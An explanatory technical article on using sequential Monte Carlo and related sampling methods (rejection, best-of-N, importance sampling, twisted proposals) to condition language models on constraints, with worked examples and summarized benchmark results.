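# Sequential Monte Carlo for Steering Language Models Toward Constraints, and How It Fails

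## What it means to condition a language model on a constraint

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a family of algorithms for sampling from a probability distribution that is easy to describe but hard to sample from directly. Statisticians and roboticists have used it for decades, for instance to estimate a robot's location from noisy sensor readings, and researchers have recently applied it to language models. The sampler grows many partial texts in parallel, weights each by how well it meets a requirement so far, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. The requirement might be that a program compiles, that a proof is correct, or that an answer contains no dangerous instructions. SMC steers the model only during generation and leaves its parameters unchanged.

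A sequential Monte Carlo sampler approximates a particular probability distribution over texts, and its success depends on how close the approximation is. We therefore first describe that distribution and the simpler methods for approximating it.

### The probability of a whole text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, we draw a token from those probabilities, append it, and repeat until we draw an end marker.

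The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁x₂) × …

with one factor for each of the T tokens. The bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "cat" 0.05 after "The", "sleeps" 0.1 after "The cat", and the end marker 0.5 after that. Then the text "The cat sleeps" has probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Every complete text gets a number in this way, and the numbers add up to one. An unmodified model is therefore a probability distribution over whole texts, the base model p. (The prompt is fixed throughout, so the notation leaves it out.)

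Drawing a text from p and computing p(x) for a given text x both take little compute. The methods below are designed to use only these two operations.

### Potentials and the target distribution

A potential φ is a function that represents a requirement by giving each text a score of zero or more. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use potentials for signals as different as a type-checker's output, the result of running code on a test case, and another language model's critique. Some potentials are hard constraints, with φ equal to 1 for a text that passes and 0 for one that fails, and others give graded scores.

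The target distribution σ is the base model reweighted by the potential:

σ(x) = p(x) φ(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y) φ(y) over all complete texts y.

Dividing by the normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one again. Z is also the average potential of a sample from p.

For a hard constraint, the formula gives probability zero to texts that fail and p(x)/Z to a text x that passes, where Z is the probability that a sample from the base model passes. This is the definition of conditional probability, so the target σ is the base model conditioned on passing. Passing texts keep their relative odds, so if the base model makes one valid answer three times as likely as another, σ does too.

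Conditioning preserves the relative odds of the texts that meet the constraint, which matters when an application needs varied outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fuzzing, which means testing software by feeding it many automatically generated inputs. The inputs have to be valid, or the program rejects them, and varied, or they all exercise the same lines of code. A sampler that kept producing the same valid file would satisfy the constraint but find almost no bugs. Preserving the odds matters less in some other applications. For example, someone who wants a single correct proof may not care which one it is. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models mathematical reasoning as sampling from σ with φ = 1 for a correct solution, and suggests that theory may have to look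 beyond sampling accuracy to explain the results.

The formula also applies when the property is undesirable. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) notes that φ can be an indicator of bad behaviour. Samples from σ are then outputs that show this behaviour, which are what a red team (people paid to find a system's failures) wants.

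### A two-branch example

A very small model can illustrate most of what can go wrong. Its first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Only 1% of continuations after A satisfy the constraint, compared with 90% after B.

| First token | Probability under p | Chance that the text passes | Product | Share under σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |

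The products add up to Z = 0.099, so about one in ten samples from the base model satisfies the constraint. Dividing each product by Z gives the last column. Although the base model starts with A nine times out of ten, the target starts with B ten times out of eleven.

Three measures of the gap between two distributions recur in the theory. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of σ from p, written KL(σ‖p), is the average of log(σ(x)/p(x)) over texts drawn from σ. The chi-square divergence is the average of σ(x)/p(x) over the same texts, minus one. Because it omits the logarithm, it is far more sensitive to occasional texts with very large ratios. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

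With a hard constraint, the ratio σ(x)/p(x) equals 1/Z on every passing text, so all three measures depend only on Z. KL(σ‖p) is log(1/Z), or about 2.3 in the example (with natural logarithms). The chi-square divergence is 1/Z − 1, about 9.1. The total variation distance is 1 − Z, about 0.9, attained by the event that a text passes the constraint. In the other direction, KL(p‖σ) is infinite because p often produces texts that have probability zero under σ.

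### Rewards and the KL penalty

Developers usually steer models by training them, with reinforcement learning against a reward r(x) that measures how good a text is. If training simply maximised the average reward, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on a handful of ties. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even with a flawless reward. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then seeks the distribution π with the highest value of

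(average of r under π) − (1/β) KL(π‖p).

A large β makes the penalty weak and the steering strong. (Papers differ here. Korbak and colleagues write β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of the β used above.)

The solution to this problem is a target distribution of the kind already defined, with potential φ(x) = exp(β r(x)). The proof takes three lines. Multiply the objective by β, which does not change where its maximum lies. By the definition of KL divergence, the result is the average under π of

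log exp(β r(x)) − log(π(x)/p(x)) = −log( π(x) / (p(x) φ(x)) ).

Since p(x) φ(x) = Z σ(x), that average equals log Z − KL(π‖σ). The first term is constant, and the KL divergence is nonnegative and zero only when π = σ, so the average is largest there.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace this result to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. They also note that at β = 0 the optimum is the base model itself, and that as β grows without limit, the optimum tends to pure reward maximisation among the texts the base model can produce. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same optimum holds for any source of reward, including a score learned from human preferences or an automatic check of correctness, but that practical training algorithms optimise approximations to this objective.

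In the two-branch example, suppose a passing text has reward 1 and a failing text has reward 0. At β = 5, a passing text has potential e⁵, about 148, a failing text has potential 1, and the soft target puts 94% of its probability on passing texts. Even a perfect sampler would therefore produce failing texts 6% of the time. The soft target becomes the conditioned model only in the limit of large β.

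Reinforcement learning and sampling at generation time are thus two ways to approximate the same distribution, σ. Training changes the model's parameters until its ordinary samples resemble σ, while a sampler leaves the parameters unchanged and uses extra computation on every request. For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit of this view is that it separates two kinds of failure. The potential may misdescribe what people want, which better sampling cannot fix, or the method may fail to approximate the target that the potential defines.

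### Why exact sampling is hard

The verdict on a text comes at the end, while its tokens come one at a time from the start. To draw the first token from σ, one has to know how often each possible first token leads to success, averaged over everything that might follow it. In general,

σ(next token | text so far) = p(next token | text so far) × (average potential once the token is added) / (average potential before it is added).

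In the two-branch example, the averages are known, so the base model's probability of 0.9 for token A becomes 0.9 × 0.01/0.099 = 1/11, as in the table. For a real model, the average runs over every possible continuation, and there are too many to enumerate. The SMC literature calls this expected future potential the optimal twist function. If we could compute it, we could sample from σ token by token without wasting any samples. Locally constrained decoding doesn't need it, but only blocks tokens that make success impossible. In the example, neither A nor B does, so the sampler still chooses A nine times in ten.

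Even simple constraints can require sums too large to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) observes that finding the probability that a text of T tokens ends in the word "love" requires summing over roughly |V|^T texts, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 20 tokens, the sum has about 10⁹⁴ terms.

According to *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026), no shortcut can avoid the sum in general. Pachet and Roy construct a language model from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. The model first writes m random bits, one for each variable. If these values make the formula true, the model stops; otherwise it writes one more symbol and then stops. Each step is quick to compute. But the probability that the text has length exactly m + 1, counting the end marker, equals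 the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2ᵐ. A method that computed Z exactly for the constraint "stop at this length" could therefore count the solutions of any such formula. This makes computing Z #P-hard, and no efficient method is known for #P-hard problems.

The theorem concerns exact answers in the worst case. One can still estimate Z from samples when Z is large, and the models people use are not built around logic puzzles. Some constraints are also easy. To condition on how a text begins, one starts generating from that beginning. In older Markov models, where the next token depends on a bounded summary of the past, dynamic programming can compute the sum for many constraints, including fixed length. A modern language model has no such summary, because its next token may depend on everything before it.

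### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

For a hard constraint, rejection sampling draws exactly from σ without having to predict how a partial text will continue. It draws complete texts from p until one satisfies the constraint, and keeps that one. Each draw passes with probability Z, so the average number of tries is 1/Z, about ten in the two-branch example. With a graded potential φ, the method also needs an upper bound M on φ. It keeps a text x with probability φ(x)/M, and the average number of tries becomes M/Z.

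In practice, Z can be too small for this method to be efficient. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for test scripts for the SQLite database, and 2 of 500 samples obeyed the grammar of such scripts. Two successes give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that Z is near 0.004, so a usable script would take about 250 complete generations on average, with no guaranteed upper bound. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes exact variants that remember invalid beginnings and never draw them again, which saves more computation the earlier a text goes wrong. These variants would do little for branch A, where a bad start can almost always still lead to a valid text.

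A rare target takes more computation to reach, and it also magnifies errors in the scoring. The number 1/Z equals the chi-square divergence plus one, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call the coverage coefficient of the base model, C. They consider a reward model (a network trained to predict the true reward) with a given mean squared error on ordinary samples. They prove that when C is at least 16, any method of selecting outputs can fall short of the desired level of true reward by at least about a quarter of the square root of C times that error.

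The most common alternative is best-of-N, which draws N texts from p and returns the one with the highest score. With a pass-or-fail score and ties broken at random, this is rejection sampling with a cap on the number of tries. If at least one text passes, the output is an exact sample from σ. The probability that none passes, so that the output fails the constraint, is (1 − Z)ᴺ. This is also the total variation distance between the output distribution and σ. In the two-branch example, it is 35% for N = 10 and about 4% for N = 32.

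When rewards are graded, best-of-N samples from a different distribution than σ. Take three possible answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and base probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At β = 1, the target gives them probabilities of 21%, 47% and 32%. Best-of-4 gives 6%, 59% and 34%, which is not far off, but best-of-32 puts 97% on the top answer. The extra samples move the distribution further from the target because N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of the steering.

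*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had given as the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them preferred. Best-of-N returns the preferred output with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, so its divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly right when every output is very improbable and N is small enough that repeats are unlikely. Under certain simplifying assumptions, best-of-N approaches an optimal target as N grows, but Wang and colleagues stress that it need not be close to that target at finite N.

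Strong selection is risky when the score is only a stand-in for what people want. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-N first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when this happens. For large N, accuracy depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate the very highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve and those of incorrect answers are spread widely enough, incorrect answers eventually dominate as N grows, even though their average score is lower.

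### Importance sampling

Importance sampling separates the two jobs. It draws N texts from a proposal q, which may be the base model or any other distribution that can produce every text the target allows, and it gives each text an importance weight

w(x) = p(x) φ(x) / q(x).

The weights correct for how often q produces each text relative to the target, so a text it produces too often gets a small weight and one it produces too rarely gets a large one. The average of the weights is an unbiased estimate of Z, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to Z. Dividing each weight by the sum of all N gives self-normalised weights, which add up to one. The method then picks one of the N texts at random, using these weights as probabilities. The division makes the method practical because the unknown Z would appear in every weight as the same factor, and so it cancels.

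Suppose q chooses A and B with equal probability in the two-branch example and otherwise follows p. A passing text that starts with A has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, a passing text that starts with B has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and failures have weight 0. Now 45.5% of samples pass instead of 9.9%, but 99% of the passing samples start with B, compared with 91% under the target. The weights correct this difference. A contributes 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.009 and B contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, which are the products in the table, with the same sum Z.

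When the proposal is the base model, the weight is just φ(x). With φ = exp(β r), the procedure is called soft best-of-N. It draws N texts and chooses one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β r). As β grows, this approaches ordinary best-of-N, which always takes the text with the highest reward. For a fixed β, more samples bring the output distribution closer to the target, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/N. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that the output is never further from the base model, in KL divergence, than the target is. Too few samples therefore leave the model under-steered, which is less of a problem when the concern is exploiting a faulty reward than when the potential is needed to keep bad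 outputs out.

How large N must be depends on how closely q matches σ. If they were identical, every weight would equal Z and a single sample would be enough. If they differ a lot, most weights are close to zero and a few texts determine the estimate. The effective sample size is a common measure of how many texts contribute. With the base model as proposal and N = 10 in the two-branch example, there is a 35% chance that no text starts with B, and about the same chance that every weight is zero, which leaves no text to choose.

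Loula and colleagues point out another weakness, which importance sampling shares with rejection and best-of-N. The weights take effect only once the texts are complete, even when a partial text already gives strong evidence of how it will end. Of ten samples from the two-branch model, nine on average start with A, and the sampler generates all nine in full although each has a one in a hundred chance of passing.

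## How sequential Monte Carlo generates text

Sequential Monte Carlo is importance sampling that applies the weights while the texts are still being generated. In the two-branch example, it can drop, after one token, most of the texts that start with A and use the computation for texts that start with B.

*Sampling for Quality* (2026) traces the method, which engineers call the particle filter, to work by Gordon and colleagues in 1993. From about 2011, computational linguists applied it to older statistical models for tasks such as splitting text into words and parsing sentences. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Meta's LLaMA models and introduced a software library in which the user writes the constraint as a short program.

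### The steps of the algorithm

The potential φ scores only complete texts, so the sampler scores partial ones with a twist function ψ, which estimates the expected potential of the completed text. ψ may be a trained network or a hand-written check, such as whether a program has run without errors so far. We set ψ to 1 for the empty text and to φ for a complete one.

The sampler starts with N empty texts, each with weight 1, and repeats three steps:

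1. Extend each unfinished particle by one token, drawn from the proposal q.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by the incremental weight (below).
3. Resample: draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give each one the average of the old weights.

When every particle has reached its end marker, the sampler picks one at random, in proportion to weight, and returns it. The incremental weight is

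p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × ψ(x₁…xₜ) / ψ(x₁…xₜ₋₁).

The ratio p/q corrects for drawing from q instead of p, as in ordinary importance sampling. The ratio of twists is above 1 if the new token raised the estimated chance that the text will satisfy the constraint, and below 1 if it lowered that chance.

With N = 10 and the base model as proposal, nine particles draw A and one draws B in a typical run of the two-branch example. The exact twists are 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, so the B particle has weight 0.9 out of a total of 0.99. Resampling therefore fills each of the ten places with a copy of the B particle with probability 10/11, which is B's share under σ. About eight of the ten finished texts then satisfy the constraint, compared with one in ten for the base model.

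But resampling can only copy existing particles. In 35% of runs, no particle draws B, so the run succeeds only if at least one of its ten texts starting with A passes. Overall, about 32% of runs end with no passing text, only slightly better than the 35% for best-of-10.

The advantage is much larger when generating a text requires several correct choices in sequence. Suppose there are three such choices, the base model makes each correctly one time in ten, and a check detects a wrong choice immediately. Z is then 0.001, and best-of-50 finds a passing text only 5% of the time, because a single text has to get all three choices right. With 50 particles and resampling after every choice, only one particle needs to choose correctly each time, and the sampler succeeds in 98% of runs.

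The proposal can also enforce part of the constraint. Lew and colleagues asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Locally constrained decoding blocks only tokens that break the rule immediately, so the model wrote "mortg" and could not finish the word. SMC can use the same blocking in its proposal and correct for it with the weights. When q blocks the forbidden tokens and renormalises over the rest, p/q equals the base model's total probability for the allowed tokens. If the allowed tokens after "mortg" have a total probability of 1%, the particle's weight falls to a hundredth of its value, and resampling will probably drop it. With this correction, the model produced complete sentences about the Fed buying debt.

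Beam search, a common way to generate text, also keeps several partial texts at once, but it searches for the most probable complete text. In the same example without the word limit, a wide beam returned the single word "no". The model gives this continuation a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but any single long continuation is even less probable. Widening the beam worsens this bias towards short texts, while adding particles to SMC brings its output closer to σ.

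### Why only the final target matters

The incremental weight above is a case of a more general formula. SMC can follow any series of intermediate targets γ₁, γ₂, …, γ_T, which are non-negative scores for partial texts and need not add up to one. The incremental weight is then

γₜ(x₁…xₜ) / ( γₜ₋₁(x₁…xₜ₋₁) × q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ),

and choosing γₜ = p(x₁…xₜ) ψ(x₁…xₜ) gives the version with twists.

Now multiply the incremental weights of a complete text, leaving resampling aside for the moment. Each intermediate γ appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so all of them cancel except the last. (The starting value γ₀ is 1.) What remains is

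γ_T(x) / q(x) = p(x) φ(x) / q(x),

the ordinary importance weight. For example, a text whose twists are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 before it finally passes gets the factors 0.5/1, 0.2/0.5, 0.8/0.2 and 1/0.8, whose product is 1. The low score in the middle leaves no trace in the final weight. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove the same identity for samplers that combine several language models.

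The twist function ψ therefore affects which partial texts survive, and a poor one wastes particles, but it does not change the distribution that the sampler approaches as N grows. However, ψ must not be zero for a partial text that could still succeed, because no later factor can bring a weight back from zero. The proposal must also give some probability to every text that the target allows.

Some published samplers use step scores that do not cancel. The blog post *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* steers a small model of children's stories towards sadness by multiplying the weight by exp(η r) after every token, where r is the sadness score of the text so far and η sets the strength. The scores add up, so the target gives more weight to stories that are sad throughout than to stories that are sad only at the end. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time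 Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes a similar rule for mathematical reasoning, which multiplies the weight at every step by a factor from a process reward model (a model trained to score partial solutions). If every step scores 0.9, a five-step solution ends with weight 0.59 and a ten-step solution with 0.35, so this target gives more weight to short solutions. Dividing each score by the previous one would restore the cancellation, but it would also change the target distribution, and a developer may want either one.

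### What the algorithm guarantees

The average of the N final weights is an unbiased estimate of Z for any N, even N = 1. This is because the expected total weight of the particles that hold a given partial text, divided by N, is γₜ after t steps. It starts at 1 for the empty text. If it is γₜ₋₁ for each partial text after t − 1 steps, then in the next step a fraction q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) of that weight moves to the text extended by xₜ, and the incremental weight multiplies it by γₜ/(γₜ₋₁ q), which gives γₜ.

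Resampling does not change these expectations. If W is the total weight, a particle with weight w gets Nw/W copies on average, each with weight W/N. The copies therefore have a combined expected weight of w. At the end, each complete text x has expected weight p(x) φ(x), and these expected weights add up to Z.

The guarantee for the returned text is weaker, since its distribution matches the target exactly only in the limit of large N. Picking a particle in proportion to its weight means dividing by the total weight, which is random, and this biases the output. Suppose there are two possible texts, equally likely under p, with potentials 1 and 3. Then Z is 2, and the target gives the second text a probability of 75%. With one particle and q = p, the estimate of Z is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so it is right on average, but the sampler returns the second text only 50% of the time. With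 two particles, it does so 62.5% of the time, and with ten, 73%.

Resampling makes the error from using a finite number of particles, N, harder to analyse because particles that share an ancestor are no longer independent. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mean squared error of a single round of weighting shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the bound does not cover errors that accumulate over many rounds.

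### When to resample

The simplest samplers resample after every token, even when the weights are equal. Resampling ten equally weighted particles leaves only 6.5 distinct ones on average and has no benefit. Most implementations therefore resample only when the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), falls below a chosen fraction of N. It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the two-branch run it is 0.99² / (0.9² + 9 × 0.01²), or about 1.2 out of ten, so the sampler resamples. Loula and colleagues give N/3 as an example of a threshold, while Chan and colleagues use 0.9N.

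Lew and colleagues avoid duplicates differently, by extending each particle several times and then choosing N distinct ones from the enlarged set. They adjust the weights so that the estimate of Z stays unbiased. Loula and colleagues compared this scheme with ordinary resampling on database queries. Despite having the equivalent of 15 particles rather than 10, it scored 0.607 to ordinary resampling's 0.620, a difference within the margin of error.

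A step can be longer than one token. Emara and colleagues extend every particle by a block of several tokens before they compare weights, and samplers for mathematical reasoning often resample after each reasoning step. For Python programs, Loula and colleagues wait until every particle has completed a line, because an unfinished line usually cannot run and checking it would provide no useful information. Comparing programs after the same number of lines is also fairer than comparing them after the same number of tokens, when one program may already have passed a test that another has yet to reach. However, longer steps give the sampler fewer chances to drop a bad text early.

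### Computing cost

At each step the model has to process N texts, but this need not take N times as long as processing one. To generate a token, the processor has to load all of the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and it can use the loaded parameters for many texts at once. Emara and colleagues estimate that the hardware they model can process about 295 tokens together before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. By that estimate, running ten particles per request adds little time for up to 29 simultaneous requests. Beyond that, the time grows in proportion to N, so a busy commercial service may need close to N times as much processor time as it would with one text per request.

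Emara and colleagues use SMC to speed up generation. They impose no constraint, so their target is a large model's own distribution. A small model drafts a block of tokens for each particle, and the large model computes the weights and adds one token of its own. The method was 5.2 times as fast as ordinary generation, with accuracy within 3% of the large model's.

Particles share much of their text after resampling, so Lew and colleagues store the model's intermediate results for every prefix it has processed, which keeps copies of a particle from repeating the work. They estimate that the total computation is close to that of beam search. Chan and colleagues measured how long an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took to generate structured data under two prompts at once. Generating a single text by combining the prompts token by token took 1.9 seconds. SMC took 4.6 seconds with 10 particles,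 8.6 with 25 and 19.5 with 75.

The main experiments of both Loula and Chan used only ten particles. In other fields, N is typically between 100 and 100,000, according to *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026).

### Seven methods on four tasks

Loula and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of SMC with its simpler relatives. They separate potentials by how much computation they need. A grammar check is fast enough to apply to every possible next token, so the sampler uses it in the proposal, as in locally constrained decoding. Running a program or a simulation is too slow for that, so the sampler does it only for the tokens it has drawn and uses the result in the weight. The incremental weight is the total probability of the allowed tokens, multiplied by the ratio of the slow potential's value after the new token to its value before. The slow potential,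 applied to partial texts, serves as the twist function.

| Task | Base model | Cheap potential | Expensive potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference: translate a goal for stacking blocks into a formal planning language | Llama 3.1 8B | Syntax of the language | Simulate a correct plan and check that it achieves the goal as written so far |
| Molecules: write a new drug-like molecule in a text notation | Llama 3.1 8B | Syntax of the notation | Check that the partial molecule is chemically possible |
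| Data science: write Python code | Llama 70B | None | Run the code so far on a test case and look for errors |
| Text-to-SQL: turn a question into a database query | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SQL syntax | Check that each column belongs to the table named |

The seven methods combine the components of SMC in different ways. "Weight correction" means multiplying a particle's weight by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which compensates for blocking being based only on the next token. Each score is an average over the final particles, weighted if the method uses weights. The scores measure accuracy, except for molecules, where they are a standard index of drug-likeness between 0 and 1.

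| Method (N = 10 where it uses weights) | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar (locally constrained decoding) | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Grammar, weight correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Grammar, weight correction, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Grammar, expensive potential | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
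| Grammar, expensive potential, weight correction (full importance sampling) | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All components (full SMC) | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The data-science column has gaps because the model already wrote grammatical Python, so there was nothing for a grammar to correct. Full SMC scored highest on every task, though its lead over importance sampling on text-to-SQL was negligible.

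Weight correction gave only modest gains. Without the expensive potential, it added about 0.04 on molecules and text-to-SQL but did not help on goal inference. With the expensive potential, it helped only on text-to-SQL. Loula and colleagues suggest that the bias of locally constrained decoding may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose, where Lew and colleagues found it severe.

The compute-intensive potentials improved results much more. Adding them to locally constrained decoding raised the score by about 0.20 on goal inference and molecules, and by 0.02 on text-to-SQL. In data science, the error check raised accuracy from 0.213 to 0.346 without resampling.

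Adding resampling to full importance sampling raised the score from 0.257 to 0.419 on goal inference, from 0.404 to 0.577 on molecules and from 0.346 to 0.407 on data science, but made no difference on text-to-SQL. Surprisingly, resampling with grammar weights alone reached 0.401 on goal inference, almost as high as the full method with its simulator. The probability of the allowed tokens was evidently a good early sign of which texts were going wrong on that task. Resampling on the grammar weights did not help on molecules, where this probability was evidently not a good early sign.

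SMC also needed fewer particles. With five, it matched or beat full importance sampling with 50 on molecules (0.552 against 0.389), data science (0.224 against 0.218, now with an 8-billion-parameter model) and text-to-SQL (0.620 against 0.626, a difference within the margin of error). On goal inference, SMC with ten particles did slightly better than full importance sampling with 50. Its score there kept rising with more particles, to 0.611 with 50, but on molecules and text-to-SQL the scores hardly changed between 5 and 50.

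With SMC, smaller models outperformed larger ones on every task except text-to-SQL. A 1-billion-parameter model with full SMC scored 0.517 on molecules, compared with 0.132 for the 8-billion-parameter base model, and also beat that model on goal inference. On data science, the 8-billion-parameter model with SMC beat the 70-billion-parameter one. Loula and colleagues call the overhead small because the compute-intensive checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. That figure excludes the extra computation needed to run ten particles instead of one.

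To find out whether better sampling explained the better scores, they estimated how close each method's output came to σ in KL divergence. The estimate uses the average logarithm of the estimated Z, which is higher when the output is closer to σ. They ran each method 100 times on one representative problem per task. On all four tasks, leaving out the weight correction put the output significantly further from σ, even though the correction had done little to improve the scores. Resampling brought the output significantly closer on goal inference and data science, but made no significant difference on the other two tasks.

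For molecules, then, resampling raised the score considerably without measurably improving the approximation. This is partly because the potential tests whether a molecule is chemically possible, while the score measures how drug-like it is, so a sampler can score higher without being more accurate. The weights were still informative overall. In full SMC, the correlation between an output's share of the weight and its score was about 0.8 on three of the tasks and 0.37 on data science.

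*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) later used the same division into fast and slow checks. Its goal was to get small models to use particular constructions in conversation with learners of English, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing". During generation, a simple pattern search rewards partial sentences that contain "enjoy", and a full grammatical analysis runs once at the end. This raised the success rate of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 58% to as much as 98%. Another language model graded the output, and human raters broadly agreed with it. The method always returns the particle with the highest weight instead of drawing one in proportion to weight, so the result shows that SMC can find texts that meet a constraint, but not that it samples accurately from σ.

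Resampling does not always contribute as much as it did for Loula and colleagues. Chan and colleagues used SMC to find texts that are probable under two different prompts, and varied the resampling threshold from zero, which means never resampling, to 0.9N. On three tasks with three models each, average accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points. They attribute their gains mainly to the weights and much less to resampling, the reverse of the pattern in Loula's experiments. A likely reason is that a program that crashes on its third line loses all its weight at once, while two prompts for the same task seldom give a partial answer such different probabilities. That leaves few low-weight samples for resampling to replace.

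## Twist functions that look ahead

Loula and colleagues could write their twist functions by hand because a half-written program can crash and a half-written molecule can be chemically impossible. Many requirements can't be checked this early. A toxicity classifier is designed to score finished text, and a product review that begins "I bought this" may end with one star or five. For these requirements, the sampler needs an estimate of how a partial text is likely to end.

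### The optimal twist

After t steps, the particles approximate the intermediate target γₜ = p(x₁…xₜ) ψ(x₁…xₜ). Dividing γₜ by its sum Zₜ over all partial texts of t tokens gives a probability distribution πₜ, which Zhao and colleagues call the twisted target. The finished texts can follow σ only if their first t tokens follow σₜ, the distribution that σ gives to those tokens. The best twist therefore makes πₜ equal to σₜ.

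To find it, add up σ over all the ways a partial text can continue:

σₜ(x₁…xₜ) = p(x₁…xₜ) / Z × Σ p(continuation | x₁…xₜ) φ(x₁…xₜ, continuation).

The sum is the average potential of the finished text when the base model writes the rest. So πₜ equals σₜ when ψ is proportional to that average, and we define the optimal twist as

ψ*(x₁…xₜ) = average of φ over completions of x₁…xₜ drawn from p.

A constant factor makes no difference, because it multiplies the weight of every particle equally.

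The optimal twist also obeys a one-step recursion. The average over all completions is the average, over the next token v, of the averages that follow each v:

ψ*(x₁…xₜ) = Σ p(v | x₁…xₜ) ψ*(x₁…xₜ v), summed over all tokens v.

In the two-branch example, the twists are 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so the value for the empty text is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, which is Z. The recursion starts from complete texts, where ψ* equals φ, and works backwards. Computing ψ* exactly would require visiting every possible text, so practical methods approximate it. McCurdy and colleagues note that the weights vary less the more closely the approximation tracks φ on partial texts.

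### Building the twist into the proposal

Even with exact twists, the ten-particle sampler in the two-branch example failed in about 32% of runs, because the base model chose the first tokens and often never chose B. The remedy is to use the twist when drawing the token as well:

q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ψ(x₁…xₜ) / S,

where S is the sum of p(v | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ψ(x₁…xₜ₋₁ v) over all tokens v. This is the twist-induced proposal. To find the weight it leaves, substitute it into the incremental weight. The ratio p/q equals S/ψ(x₁…xₜ), and multiplying by ψ(x₁…xₜ)/ψ(x₁…xₜ₋₁) gives

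S / ψ(x₁…xₜ₋₁).

The new token cancels out, so the weight does not depend on which token the sampler drew. Zhao and colleagues prove that this proposal minimizes the variance of the weights at a single step.

The remaining weight is the average twist of a partial text's one-token extensions divided by the twist of the partial text itself. For the optimal twist, the recursion makes these two equal, so the weight is 1. If a trained network instead gives a partial text a twist of 0.4 but the extensions average 0.3, the particle loses a quarter of its weight, which corrects for the earlier overestimate.

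With the optimal twist, a single particle is enough for exact sampling. In the two-branch example it draws A with probability 1/11 and B with probability 10/11, as σ requires. It chooses every later token in the same way, so it never produces a text that fails. Its final weight is always exactly Z. (The first step contributes a factor of 0.099, because ψ is 1 for the empty text, and every later step a factor of 1.)

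However, the twist has to be exact at every token. If it is exact only for the first token and the base model writes the rest without a twist, 82% of texts pass. Of those, 99.9% start with B, compared with 91% under σ, and the weights have to correct the difference.

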